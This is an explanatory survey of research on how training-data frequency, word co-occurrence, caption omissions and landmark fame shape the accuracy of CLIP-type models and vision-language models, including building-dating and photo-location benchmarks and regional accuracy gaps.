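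Wen and colleagues measured how often 41 public CLIP models predicted each ImageNet class and how often they were right. The models were trained on between 12 million and 2.5 billion image-caption pairs. Accuracy on a class depended less on its frequency in the training data than it did in supervised classifiers, and how often a model predicted a class was nearly unrelated to that frequency. The dependence on frequency also weakened as the training collections grew.

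Some very rare classes did surprisingly well. Wen and colleagues found fewer than ten captions in YFCC-15M for each of 29 ImageNet classes, yet a CLIP model trained on that collection correctly classified at least half the images in 12 of those classes. It recognised 72% of potter's wheels after training on a single matching caption, and 48% of pictures of the Kuvasz, a breed of dog, after training on none. The researchers acknowledge that their search may have missed some captions. The ordinary words "potter" and "wheel" may also be enough for a text encoder to represent the whole phrase.

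They attribute the weak link with frequency mainly to how CLIP trains. A supervised classifier compares every picture with every class on its list. In the earlier example, each of the 9,000 castle photographs pushes the score for "mosque" down a little, and only 1,000 mosque photographs push it up. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the same batch, which is a random group of picture-caption pairs. A batch of 1,024 pairs from a collection with 1,000 classes includes only about 600 of the classes, and a batch of web data includes a far smaller share because the web has so many concepts. If no caption in the batch concerns mosques, the castle photographs in it have no direct effect on the score for "mosque".

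A short calculation shows how far this could go. The wrong captions in a batch are random draws from the collection, so castle captions serve as wrong answers nine times as often as mosque captions. To minimise its loss, an ideal model has to allow for this. Its score for caption $t$ with picture $x$ is then, apart from a constant that is the same for every caption,

$$\log \frac{P(t \mid x)}{P(t)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid t)}{P(x)}$$

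The class prior no longer appears on the right-hand side. For the picture whose features were three times as likely in a mosque as in a castle, the supervised classifier gave "mosque" 25%, so its output was "castle". For the image-text model, dividing that 25% by the 10% of captions that concern mosques gives 2.5, and dividing the 75% for "castle" by 90% gives 0.83. The image-text model therefore scores "mosque" three times as high as "castle", as if the two classes had been equally common.

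Real models only approximate this ideal, so Wen and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet-Captions, about 450,000 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. They trained supervised classifiers on the labels and CLIP models on captions, with the same image network design. Some of the CLIP models got only stock sentences such as "a photo of a castle", which contain no more information than the label. These models' predictions still followed class frequency much less than the supervised classifiers' did, so richer language cannot be the whole explanation. Real, more descriptive captions improved accuracy and further weakened the dependence on frequency.

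Next they made supervised training more like CLIP's. At each step the classifier had to choose from a shortened list of the classes in the batch and some others drawn according to their frequency. This reduced its dependence on frequency to about the level of the CLIP models with stock sentences. Lists of around 100 classes worked best. This is the most convincing of the tests because it left the optimiser unchanged. The CLIP models had been trained with AdamW and the supervised classifiers with SGD, which Lezane and colleagues found is worse at learning minorities.

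When Wen and colleagues cut some classes to one photograph or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch lost this protection and failed on those classes, as the supervised classifier did. In the supervised classifier, the weight vectors for the classes without photographs collapsed together, much as in the minority collapse that Fang and colleagues described. A CLIP model did far better if it started with the text encoder from OpenAI's original CLIP, which had learned from a much larger collection. The supervised classifier matched this only with both that encoder's vectors for the class names and the shortened lists.

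The straight lines that Udandarao and colleagues drew are compatible with these weak correlations. Suppose that 40 rare classes have an average accuracy of 50% and 40 common ones an average of 70%. A plot of the averages would rise, but if accuracy within each group ranges from 5% to 100%, how common a class is says little about how accurately the model will classify it. Wen and colleagues also plotted binned averages, and found that rare classes did worse on average, with a wide spread.

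The two groups also measured different things. Like classifier B in the first section, a model can have an accuracy gap without over-predicting the common classes. One plausible reason is that a text encoder trained on few examples of a name puts that name's vector in slightly the wrong place. Some pictures that should match the name are then matched to other names nearby, whether common or not. Wen and colleagues found that the large models' worst classes were well separated from most others and were confused with only a few close neighbours. Some of those errors may be impossible to fix, because ImageNet has "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as separate classes.

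They also tested datasets other than ImageNet, and found that frequency still mattered for large models on birds, flowers and satellite images. Places365 was among the datasets tested, but they do not mention it as an exception. That is mildly encouraging for scenes and buildings, although frequency may still matter for telling apart regional styles of mosque, which may be more like telling apart birds.

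An image-text model can over-use a name for reasons not obviously connected to how often it appears in the training captions. In CLIP, the vectors for images and text form two separate clusters, and some researchers try to improve the model by moving the clusters together. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that moving them too far concentrated the model's answers on a few classes. The shift raises the scores of some names more than others, depending on the direction of each name's vector. Across ten test sets, the size of a name's boost had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of pictures given that name. A small shift often spread the answers more evenly and raised accuracy, so the unmodified model may already have favoured some names. Sato and colleagues did not count training captions, so it is unknown whether the favoured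 names were the common ones in the captions.

### Familiar things in unfamiliar company

A common object can still be hard to recognise when it appears next to something unexpected. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly pairs of words go together in LAION-400M's captions, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

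$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose "mosque" is in one caption in 1,000 and "dome" is in one in 100. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one caption in 100,000. If they actually appear together in one in 2,000, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9. A pair that occurs less often than chance has a negative PMI. PMI divides by the words' separate frequencies because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and the aim was to study pairings apart from the words themselves.

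Qu and Xie used an image generator to make 200,000 scenes, each containing an ImageNet object and another thing, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (a measure of how often two things appear together relative to chance) than for the 5% with the highest. The gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models to 13.4 in the largest.

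The generator may have drawn the unusual pairings badly, though the researchers judged its pictures realistic. They also tested real ImageNet photographs, pasting a small picture of another object at a random spot, over at most a tenth of the image. Accuracy fell more when the pasted object rarely went with the main one in captions, with a gap of 10 points between the extremes. They paired each class with objects across a range of PMI values, so differences in difficulty between classes are unlikely to explain the result. Further training on pasted photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new ones but made little difference on the generated scenes. The model may have learned only to ignore pasted objects.

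Removing the class prior does not solve this problem. In the earlier example with equal classes, 9% of the castles and 3% of the mosques matched the picture in both shape and sandy colour, so the ideal image-text score still favours "castle" by 3 to 1. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) makes the related argument that CLIP's training rule rewards associations between objects and the contexts in which they often appear. This would make an earthen mosque harder to recognise if sandy walls are strongly associated with something else in the captions and pictures. But Qu and Xie tested added objects, not building materials.

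The effect carries over to VLMs that use CLIP's image encoder. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA answered questions about pictures more accurately when the words in the question and answer had a higher PMI. The correlation was 0.70 for questions about text in images and 0.62 for more general questions. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions about things that often occur together, whether or not "yes" was correct.

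### What people leave out of captions

Some information is missing from captions because it is too obvious to mention. Linguists call this reporting bias. Someone who posts a picture of a cat and a dog will not add that it contains no parrots, and few people count the spectators at a match. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied four subjects that captions tend to omit: position ("left of"), number, negation, and time ("before", "after"). They searched LAION-2B for keywords, checked samples of the matches by hand, and estimated how many captions really describe each subject. Then they tested OpenCLIP models, which learned from LAION, with multiple-choice captions:

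| Subject | Share of LAION-2B captions | Accuracy of a large OpenCLIP model (ViT-H/14) | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 60% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 13% | 25% |
| Time | 0.2% | 59% | 50% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone is in 3.2% of the captions. The score for negation is worse than guessing because the models mostly ignore the word "not". Larger models and larger collections slowly improved the results on number but did almost nothing for the rest. Captions translated from other languages did not help, which suggests people leave out the same things whatever language they write in.

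People wrote different captions when given different instructions. Kamath and colleagues paid people to describe 100 photographs. Under the instructions from COCO, a well-known caption dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% referred to time. When the instructions explicitly asked for negation and time, the figures were 52% and 44%. The researchers could not afford to train a model from scratch on such captions, so they ran a smaller test, giving LLaVA extra training in which 39% of the examples involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

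This research didn't cover buildings, but something similar may happen with them. People who photograph their own street have little reason to write that the houses are made of brick or mud. A photograph of an earthen house can therefore be in the collection without helping a model learn the words "earthen house", and a count based on captions would miss it. But material is probably easier to learn than position or time. Kamath and colleagues point out that models handle colours well because black shoes and black horses are black in much the same way, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Mud walls also look fairly similar across buildings, so a moderate number of captions that mention them might help a lot.

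Machine-written captions could replace web captions, but they can also leave out names. *LAION-BVD* (2026) reports that ImageNet's class names occur 141 million times in 300 million web captions from DataComp, but only 21 million times in the synthetic captions for another large image collection. It links this difference to a gap in ImageNet accuracy between models trained on the two datasets. The datasets also contained different pictures, so the captions may not be the only cause.

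### Newer models

The companies behind the leading VLMs do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count the concepts in it. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) used word frequencies in Google Books as a substitute. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on 495 videos of faces, 45 for each of 11 emotions. The correlation between how often an emotion's name appears in English and the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen. With Chinese word frequencies, it was 0.63 and 0.75.

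These correlations are high, but each is based on only 11 points. "Contempt" and "helplessness" are rarer words than "happiness", and the emotions are probably also harder to see in a face. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in specialised video classifiers not trained on captions. One scored 0.70 on happiness and 0.18 on contempt. But they had trained those classifiers on a set in which contempt was rare, so the comparison does not separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

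Newer CLIP-type models are not always better at recognizing unusual concepts. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on 560 such concepts in seven categories, including "cultural blindspots". A model passed on an image if its match with the right name exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set for each model using ordinary pictures. The average pass rate was 62% for models from 2021, 74% for 2022, 63% for 2023, 75% for 2024 and 73% for 2025. The researchers did not count how often the concepts occur in training data, and about half of the images came from image generators. The test also differs from choosing the best name on a list, because a model can miss the threshold and still rank the right name first.

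## Are famous buildings understood or remembered?

A model can estimate the age of a church from visible features such as pointed windows or a concrete frame, and this works for any church in the same style. It can also recognize a particular church and give the date from its training data, which works only for churches in that data. A good score on famous buildings could come from either method.

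The caption studies counted types of object, such as cash machines, so they could not separate understanding from memory. Two newer benchmarks cover individual places. One found that vision-language models (VLMs) dated very famous buildings much more accurately than ordinary ones, a pattern called popularity bias. The other concerns landmark bias, in which a landmark-like feature leads a model to predict the wrong location.

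### Dating 55,546 buildings

*Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called YearGuessr. The researchers started from 90,230 pages that Wikimedia Commons files by year of completion and kept one picture per building. They then dropped 26,338 pictures that CLIP matched poorly with the phrase "a building facade", which may have removed some of the buildings least like those in CLIP's training data. That left 55,546 buildings in 157 countries, dated between 1001 and 2024, 63% of them in the Americas. The researchers used each building's Wikipedia page views from July 2023 to July 2024 as a proxy for fame.

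They tested models on 11,087 of the buildings. The table gives the percentage of dates that were within five years of the recorded one:

| Model | Under 100 views | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 26.9 | 31.9 | 40.3 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0 | 21.3 | 23.8 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.8 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 32.0 | 43.4 |
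| Grok 2 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 32.7 |
| CLIP, no further training | 13.5 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| YearCLIP, trained on the dataset | 20.4 | 19.7 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 9.7 |

The first five models are VLMs. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the largest gap between the least-viewed and most-viewed buildings, at 34 percentage points. All 28 VLMs in the full results did better on the most-viewed group than on the least-viewed one, though some differences were tiny.

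ConvNeXt, an ordinary image network, went slightly the other way, with accuracy falling from 16.6% on the least-viewed buildings to 12.7% on the most-viewed. It had learned to date buildings from the 33,337 in the training set, none of which were in the test, so it had no stored dates for the test buildings and had to rely on visible features. If famous buildings were easier to date by eye, ConvNeXt should have done better on them too. The VLMs' advantage on famous buildings probably came from the enormous amount of web text and pictures they had learned from, in which these buildings often appear with their names and dates.

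Famous buildings may even be harder to date from their appearance. Szu-Tu and colleagues suggest renovations and mixed styles as reasons. Age could be another. ConvNeXt's average error was 538 years for buildings from before 1150 and 30 years for those built since 1950, and the most famous buildings probably include more old ones, though the researchers don't report ages by popularity. If famous buildings are harder to date, the VLMs' lead on them understates how much memory helps.

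CLIP complicates this account, because it also learned from web pictures and captions but did worse on famous buildings. Perhaps web captions often name a building without giving its date. A VLM also contains a language model trained on encyclopedia articles and guidebooks, so it could get the building's name from the picture and then the date from the name, whereas CLIP may have learned only the first step.

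### How solid is the 34-point gap?

The paper does not give the size of the most-viewed group, but the percentages fit a group of about 113 buildings, or 1% of the test. Scores of 58.41%, 48.67% and 43.36% correspond to 66, 55 and 49 correct answers out of 113, and the other VLM scores fit 113 as well. Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap is real, but sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from about 25 to 44 points. ConvNeXt's drop amounts to four or five buildings, which is within its margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that fame did not help it than that fame hurt it.

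The next group is much larger, with about 905 buildings. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 16 points higher on it than on the least-viewed group, a difference well beyond chance. For several other models, most of the effect disappears. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5 points higher and Grok 2 scores 4 points higher, while Claude 3 Haiku scores 1 point lower. Popularity bias in these models is largely limited to the most famous 1% of buildings.

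Model size offers another clue, since larger models can store more facts. From smallest to largest, three sizes of Gemma 3, a Google VLM, correctly dated 29, 38 and 47 of the 113 famous buildings. On the least-viewed buildings, the largest did slightly worse than the middle one. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL followed a similar pattern, with 25, 34 and 38 famous buildings dated correctly and little change on the least-viewed. These results are consistent with the extra capacity going into remembering famous buildings rather than understanding architecture. InternVL3 is an exception, as its largest model had a smaller gap between famous and least-viewed buildings than its smallest.

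Errors in the recorded dates of obscure buildings seem unlikely to explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's whole gap between famous and obscure buildings. Such errors would lower its score on obscure buildings by marking correct answers wrong. But to produce the whole gap, about 59% of the recorded dates in the least-viewed group would have to be off by more than five years, even if every date in the famous group were right. That seems far too many, and such errors would also have hurt ConvNeXt on obscure buildings. Famous buildings' dates do appear on more web pages, but this is consistent with the memory explanation, because a model would have learned the dates from those pages.

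Page views are an imperfect measure of what a model has learned from. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *GeoContext* that views record how many people look a place up, which can differ from how people use it. In San Jose, Rosicrucian Park has more than twice as many views as the Municipal Rose Garden, although Zhang and Wang consider the park a curiosity that nobody navigates by. Nobody has counted how often the YearGuessr buildings appear in any VLM's training data.

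Memory may also help models with the least-viewed buildings, because these buildings have pages that a model may have learned from. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 24% of them right, compared with 17% for ConvNeXt, but it is unclear how much of this lead comes from a better understanding of architecture. GeoCLIP, a CLIP-based model that Szu-Tu and colleagues trained on the dataset, also scored about 24% on this group, so Gemini's result does not require unusual architectural skill.

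Rebuilt buildings could help separate memory from observation, because the dataset gives their original date while the picture shows a later structure. A model that recalled the date from an encyclopedia should be less affected than one that judged by appearance. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose from 21 years on buildings that had never been renovated to 57 years on rebuilt ones, and ConvNeXt's rose from 33 to 68. The increases were similar, so there is no sign that memory helped Gemini. But rebuilt buildings make up only 0.25% of the test, or about 28 buildings, and few of them may be famous.

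### From the picture to the name

Tests of newer VLMs support the idea that a model first recognises a building and then recalls a fact about it. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, 1,257 questions that referred to a pictured thing without naming it, such as "When was this tower built?" On average, 76% of the errors occurred because the model had misidentified the thing. When the researchers supplied the name instead of the picture, the models answered 85% of those questions correctly.

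In roughly two thirds of all the errors, the model had learned the fact but did not retrieve it when shown the picture. Another language model sorted the errors by reading each model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model produced its answer. The questions also covered many things besides buildings. Still, *Tanawpamana* reports a similar pattern for Philippine heritage sites, with the tested models much better at locating a site from its name than from a photograph.

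Fame could therefore help at either step, because a famous building appears in more photographs, which makes it easier to recognise, and in more text, which makes its date easier to learn. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that looks things up in a Wikipedia-based collection before it answers, so it doesn't have to rely on facts stored in training. The system still got 74% of questions right when the subject's page had over 10,000 views a month and only 41% when the page had under 100. Some of the obscure subjects were missing from the collection, so recognition alone does not explain this gap.

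VLMs can be very good at recognising famous sites. *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026) reports that they recognised Chinese World Heritage Sites from a single image 87% of the time, and attributes this to knowledge from pretraining. They did better on questions in Chinese than in English. This might be because Chinese web pages have more information about these sites, but awkward translation of cultural terms could also explain it.

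### Las Vegas, not Paris

Stored knowledge can also make a model misread a picture that resembles something famous. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. Leading VLMs counted details such as stripes and legs correctly only 17% of the time on average. *CounterCount* (2026) found that replacing a specific name in the question with a general one, such as "this parrot" with "this animal", made no difference, so the picture alone was apparently enough to prompt the usual answer.

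A replica of a landmark can mislead a model that infers where a photograph was taken. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *HoloGeo*. In their opening example, models infer that a photograph of the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas was taken in Paris. In another, a tower of the same shape in Hangzhou, China, biases the model towards France.

The test for this effect uses three versions of each picture: the full image, the image with the landmark masked out, and the landmark alone. Let $P_{\text{full}}(y)$ be the probability that a model assigns to location $y$ given the full image, and $P_{\text{masked}}(y)$ the probability given the masked image.

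Let $y_t$ be the true location and $y_r$ the model's top answer when it receives only the landmark. Bias Intensity (BI) measures how much the landmark raises the probability of $y_r$:

$$BI = \log \frac{P_{\text{full}}(y_r)}{P_{\text{masked}}(y_r)}$$

Bias Harmfulness (BH) measures how far the landmark shifts the balance from the true location to $y_r$:

$$BH = \log \frac{P_{\text{masked}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{masked}}(y_r)} - \log \frac{P_{\text{full}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{full}}(y_r)}$$

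Suppose a photograph shows an Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas with a casino sign beside it. Given only the tower, the model's top answer is Paris. With the tower masked out, it gives Las Vegas a probability of 48% and Paris 4%. With the full picture, it gives Las Vegas 30% and Paris 60%. The tower makes Paris 15 times as probable, so BI is log 15, or 2.7. It also changes the odds of Las Vegas to Paris from 12:1 to 1:2, a factor of 24, so BH is log 24, or 3.2.

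For the real tower in Paris, $y_r$ and $y_t$ are both Paris, so BH is zero however large BI is. A high BI alone therefore doesn't indicate a fault. The paper uses a photograph of Singapore's Merlion statue as an example of negative BH, but the formula cannot produce a negative value if the landmark alone gave the right answer.

It is also reasonable for a model to lean towards Paris. Suppose that 99 out of 100 training pictures of the Eiffel Tower and its replicas come from Paris and one comes from Las Vegas. The tower alone then favours Paris by 99 to 1. If a casino sign is 300 times as likely to appear in the Las Vegas pictures, the tower and sign together favour Las Vegas by about 3 to 1. A model that still answers "Paris" may have ignored the sign, or its training data may have been even more imbalanced than 99 to 1. Zhou and colleagues blame associations learned from web data and too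 much attention to the landmark, but they cannot distinguish between these causes because they did not count training images. If the Las Vegas and Hangzhou replicas differ in how often they appear in the training data, one could test whether the rarer one produces more errors.

### Three thousand misleading photographs

The researchers used BI and BH to assemble a test called LandmarkBias-3K. They took photographs from Flickr and from Google Landmarks v2, had a detection program find the landmark in each, and calculated both measures with the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They kept 3,000 photographs for which both were above zero, after removing ambiguous ones by hand. The table gives the percentage of answers within three distances of the true location:

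| Model | 25 km (city) | 200 km (region) | 750 km (country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.5 | 35.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.8 | 28.7 | 44.6 |
| GeoAgent, built to locate photographs | 23.6 | 45.3 | 67.1 |
| HoloGeo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B after retraining | 27.3 | 47.1 | 68.2 |

The low scores result partly from how the photographs were selected. BH is zero whenever the landmark alone gives the right place, so the selection excluded every photograph that Qwen2.5-VL-72B could locate from the landmark. The test therefore omits original landmarks that the model recognised, and its results do not measure how often landmarks mislead models in general. Smaller Qwen models may also be at a disadvantage because they probably make some of the same errors as the model used for the selection.

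Most of the photographs are less extreme than the Las Vegas example. The median BI is 2.37, so the landmark made the wrong place about 11 times as probable. But the median BH is only 0.28, which means the landmark raised the odds of the wrong place over the true one by about a third. BH equals BI minus the landmark's boost to the true location, so in a typical picture the landmark must have raised the probability of the true place nearly as much, by a factor of roughly eight (medians don't subtract exactly). Masking out the landmark in such pictures could easily make the predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues do not report how accurate the models were with the landmarks masked, which would have been the most direct test.

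On YFCC4K, a random selection of ordinary Flickr photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right at city level only 11.5% of the time, compared with 16.8% on the supposedly misleading pictures. The comparison is imperfect because the sources differ, but a photograph with a somewhat misleading landmark may still be easier to locate than one with no landmark.

The paper also uses "landmark" very broadly, to include vegetation, landforms, signs and evidence of climate as well as buildings. It does not report the number of replicas. For buildings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much better at identifying the country than the city, which suggests that many errors involve a familiar regional style rather than a copy of a famous monument.

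To check whether the measures depended on the model, the researchers recalculated them with a second one, InternVL3-78B, and sorted the pictures into low, medium and high thirds. For BH, the two models put 55% of the pictures in the same third, against 33% expected by chance. They put 84% in the same or adjacent thirds, but chance alone would give 78%. Evidently, how harmful a landmark is depends a good deal on the model.

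### Retraining a model to look around

Zhou and colleagues then tried to reduce landmark bias by retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They built a set of 30,000 pictures with worked examples of reasoning. For each picture, a detection program marked several regions, such as a sign, a roof or a row of trees. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and OpenAI's o3, described the regions separately and combined the clues to infer a city. A third model checked the reasoning, and people checked a 5% sample.

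The model first learned to imitate 1,500 of these examples. It then practised on the remaining 28,500 by reinforcement learning, which means that it produced eight answers to each picture and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score for an answer was

$$r = R_{\text{format}} + 1.2\,R_{\text{geo}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{box}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{CLR}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout. $R_{\text{geo}}$ is 1 for the right city, 0.2 for only the right country and 0 for the wrong country. $R_{\text{box}}$ is the share of the marked regions that the answer covers. $R_{\text{CLR}}$ is another model's rating of the reasoning from 0 to 1, with instructions to reject reasoning that relies on a single clue when others are available.

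Suppose two answers both correctly place a picture of the real Eiffel Tower in Paris. The first covers only the tower, one of five marked regions, and gets 0.2 for its reasoning. Its total is 1 + 1.2 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 2.36. The second covers four regions, gets 0.9 for its reasoning, and scores 2.89 in total. The scoring therefore encourages the model to consider the surroundings even when the landmark alone is enough to identify the place.

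The retrained model, HoloGeo, improved on LandmarkBias-3K, but it improved by similar amounts on the standard tests:

| Test, percentage correct within 25 km | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS | 35.0 | 47.3 | 12.3 |
| IM2GPS3K | 27.9 | 38.5 | 10.6 |
| YFCC4K | 11.5 | 18.9 | 7.4 |
| LandmarkBias-3K | 16.8 | 27.3 | 10.4 |

Retraining seems more likely to have made the model better at locating photographs in general than to have overcome a particular bias. Some evidence is specific to the bias, since BI and BH were both lower after retraining and very high values were less common. Removing the reward for covering more regions also lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 43.0%, but the researchers tried this only on IM2GPS, where the difference is ten photographs out of 237. They drew the training pictures from the same two collections as LandmarkBias-3K and do not say that they kept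 the two sets apart, so some of the gain on that test might come from overlap.

### When the telling detail is unique

One explanation fits both benchmarks, which is that models link a distinctive feature to a name and then give facts about the named place. This produces the right city and probably the right date for the Eiffel Tower, but the wrong city for its Las Vegas replica, and would presumably date the replica a century too early. The evidence that fame helps with originals is stronger than the evidence that it harms answers about lookalikes, because YearGuessr's buildings were not chosen based on how models responded to them. Ideally, someone would show one model photographs of originals and their replicas and ask for the date and location of each.

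Min and colleagues also trained models to improve recognition, but by nearly the opposite method. They rewarded a model for finding a detail that identifies the thing in the picture. In one of their examples, a model describes a brick campus with a white domed stadium and wrongly answers the University of Northern Iowa. It gets the right answer, Syracuse University, when it identifies the dome as Syracuse's stadium. Inserting such a detail into a model's reasoning raised accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2 points for a general description of the picture. The difference is partly by design, because the researchers kept only details from which another model could name the thing without seeing the picture. Training models to find such details raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on three recognition tests from 35.6% to 37.7%.

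A single detail is good evidence of a place if no other place has it. The Syracuse stadium meets that condition, but the shape of the Eiffel Tower doesn't, though its height might. A model trained to look for decisive details could still mistake a replica for the original, while one trained to weigh everything in view might give too little weight to a decisive detail. Neither team tested its model on the other's benchmark.

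There are no published results on YearGuessr or LandmarkBias-3K for the leading VLMs of 2026, and BI and BH require probabilities that companies often don't provide for their models. Recent location tests also tend to leave out famous places. *Not Where You Think* (2026) removed pictures that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a landmark", so that its test would measure reasoning rather than "trivial landmark recognition". Zhang and Wang excluded the most iconic sites as too easy for models, but an early version of their program, which took candidates in Wikidata's order, returned almost only famous sights, such as the Brandenburg Gate.

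The researchers' final test covers 109 less famous sites in 30 cities and includes Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They began it after a vision-language model gave one of them the name of a more famous building a few hundred metres from the one in the photograph. LandmarkBias-3K would count that answer as correct at city level, where anything within 25 km passes. Even with a true but rough hint about the location, the two models named a place within 1 km of the right one only about half the time.

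Zhang and Wang tested five models with hints that named different places. The models repeated the name in 24.4% of answers when people commonly use the place to say where they are, and in 22.9% when hardly anyone does. There was therefore little sign that the models preferred well-known names when the user supplied them. The result may differ when a model produces the name from the picture, and Zhang and Wang did not measure how often models substitute a famous nearby place for the one shown.

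They also asked the models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 94% of the true claims but also 35% of the false ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 13% of the false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones.

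## How much worse are models on under-photographed regions, and is shortage of examples the reason?

Models recognise ordinary stoves, shops and houses less accurately in Africa and in poorer homes than in Europe and North America, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. Training data causes part of the gap, since a network trained on American pictures does much worse on Asian ones, and vice versa. But the number of training pictures in a class explains little of the gap, and the effect of location is hard to separate from the effects of income, the design of local objects and labels that fit those objects badly.

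### Household objects

In February 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial image-recognition services, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and one network trained on public data. They used 20,455 Dollar Street photographs of 117 kinds of household item, from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system gave five labels per photograph, and annotators judged whether any label was correct. On average, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for photographs from homes living on less than $50 a month than for those from homes living on more than $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

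All six systems labelled a picture of soap from a Nepalese home as food, such as cheese, bread or a burger. For soap in a British home, the labels included "sink" and "soap dispenser". All the annotators lived in the United States, so they may have rejected some labels that a Nepalese annotator would have accepted, although DeVries and colleagues thought this effect was very small.

Better models did not close the gap. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) compared 98 models, from small networks to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned images. They tested the models on a larger set of Dollar Street pictures and on GeoDE, a collection of 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken for the dataset by internet users in 19 countries. Each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came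 with an average of 1.44 extra points on three harder related tests (sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions), but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The paper's main result is that models improved 2.5 times as fast on standard tests as on the global ones.

The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street also widened, from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest. Most of this widening occurred among the weaker models. ResNets, a standard design from 2015, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model.

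The gap may have widened partly because overall accuracy rose. If models always got half as many pictures right in Africa as in Europe, the gap would be 5 points for a model that scored 10% in Europe and 20 points for one that scored 40%. Accuracy in Europe rose almost twice as fast as in Africa, which would fit a constant ratio. If so, the newer models are no more lopsided than the old ones in relative terms, although accuracy on pictures from African households still improved only about half as much.

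On GeoDE the gap was much smaller (5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model), and it did not clearly grow as models improved. GeoDE is an easier test because its classes are broader. Its pictures also come from people with internet access, whereas Dollar Street's makers sent photographers to homes with a wide range of incomes. So a comparison of Africa with Europe depends a good deal on which households are included.

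### Naming the country

Models also do unevenly when the task is to work out where a photograph comes from. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, gave six VLMs 100 Flickr photographs from each of 211 countries. The models either named the country freely or chose it from five options, four of them random wrong countries. The table gives the average percentage correct for some of the regions:

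| Region | Named freely | Chosen from five |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 85.5 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 83.8 |
| North America | 41.9 | 80.2 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 77.5 |
| South America | 20.4 | 68.7 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 68.2 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 68.0 |
| All regions | 27.7 | 76.1 |

South Asia comes first, well ahead of Western Europe, so the results don't divide simply into the West and everywhere else. Part of South Asia's lead probably comes from over-prediction. All the models named the United States, India and Brazil too often, and when they misplaced an African picture somewhere other than a similar or neighbouring country, they usually chose India. A model that often answers "India" will get more Indian pictures right. When the models choose from five options, "India" is usually not among them for an African picture, and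 the gap between South Asia and Central Africa falls from 37 points to 17, though lucky guesses also narrow it.

Using equal numbers of test pictures from each country gives countries equal weight, but it also creates a prior shift, meaning that the mix of countries differs between the training and test data. If the training data has far more American pictures than Ghanaian ones, "United States" can be the best guess for an ambiguous street scene from the web, but not for one in a balanced test. Some of the over-prediction could therefore occur because the model has accurately learned the web's proportions.

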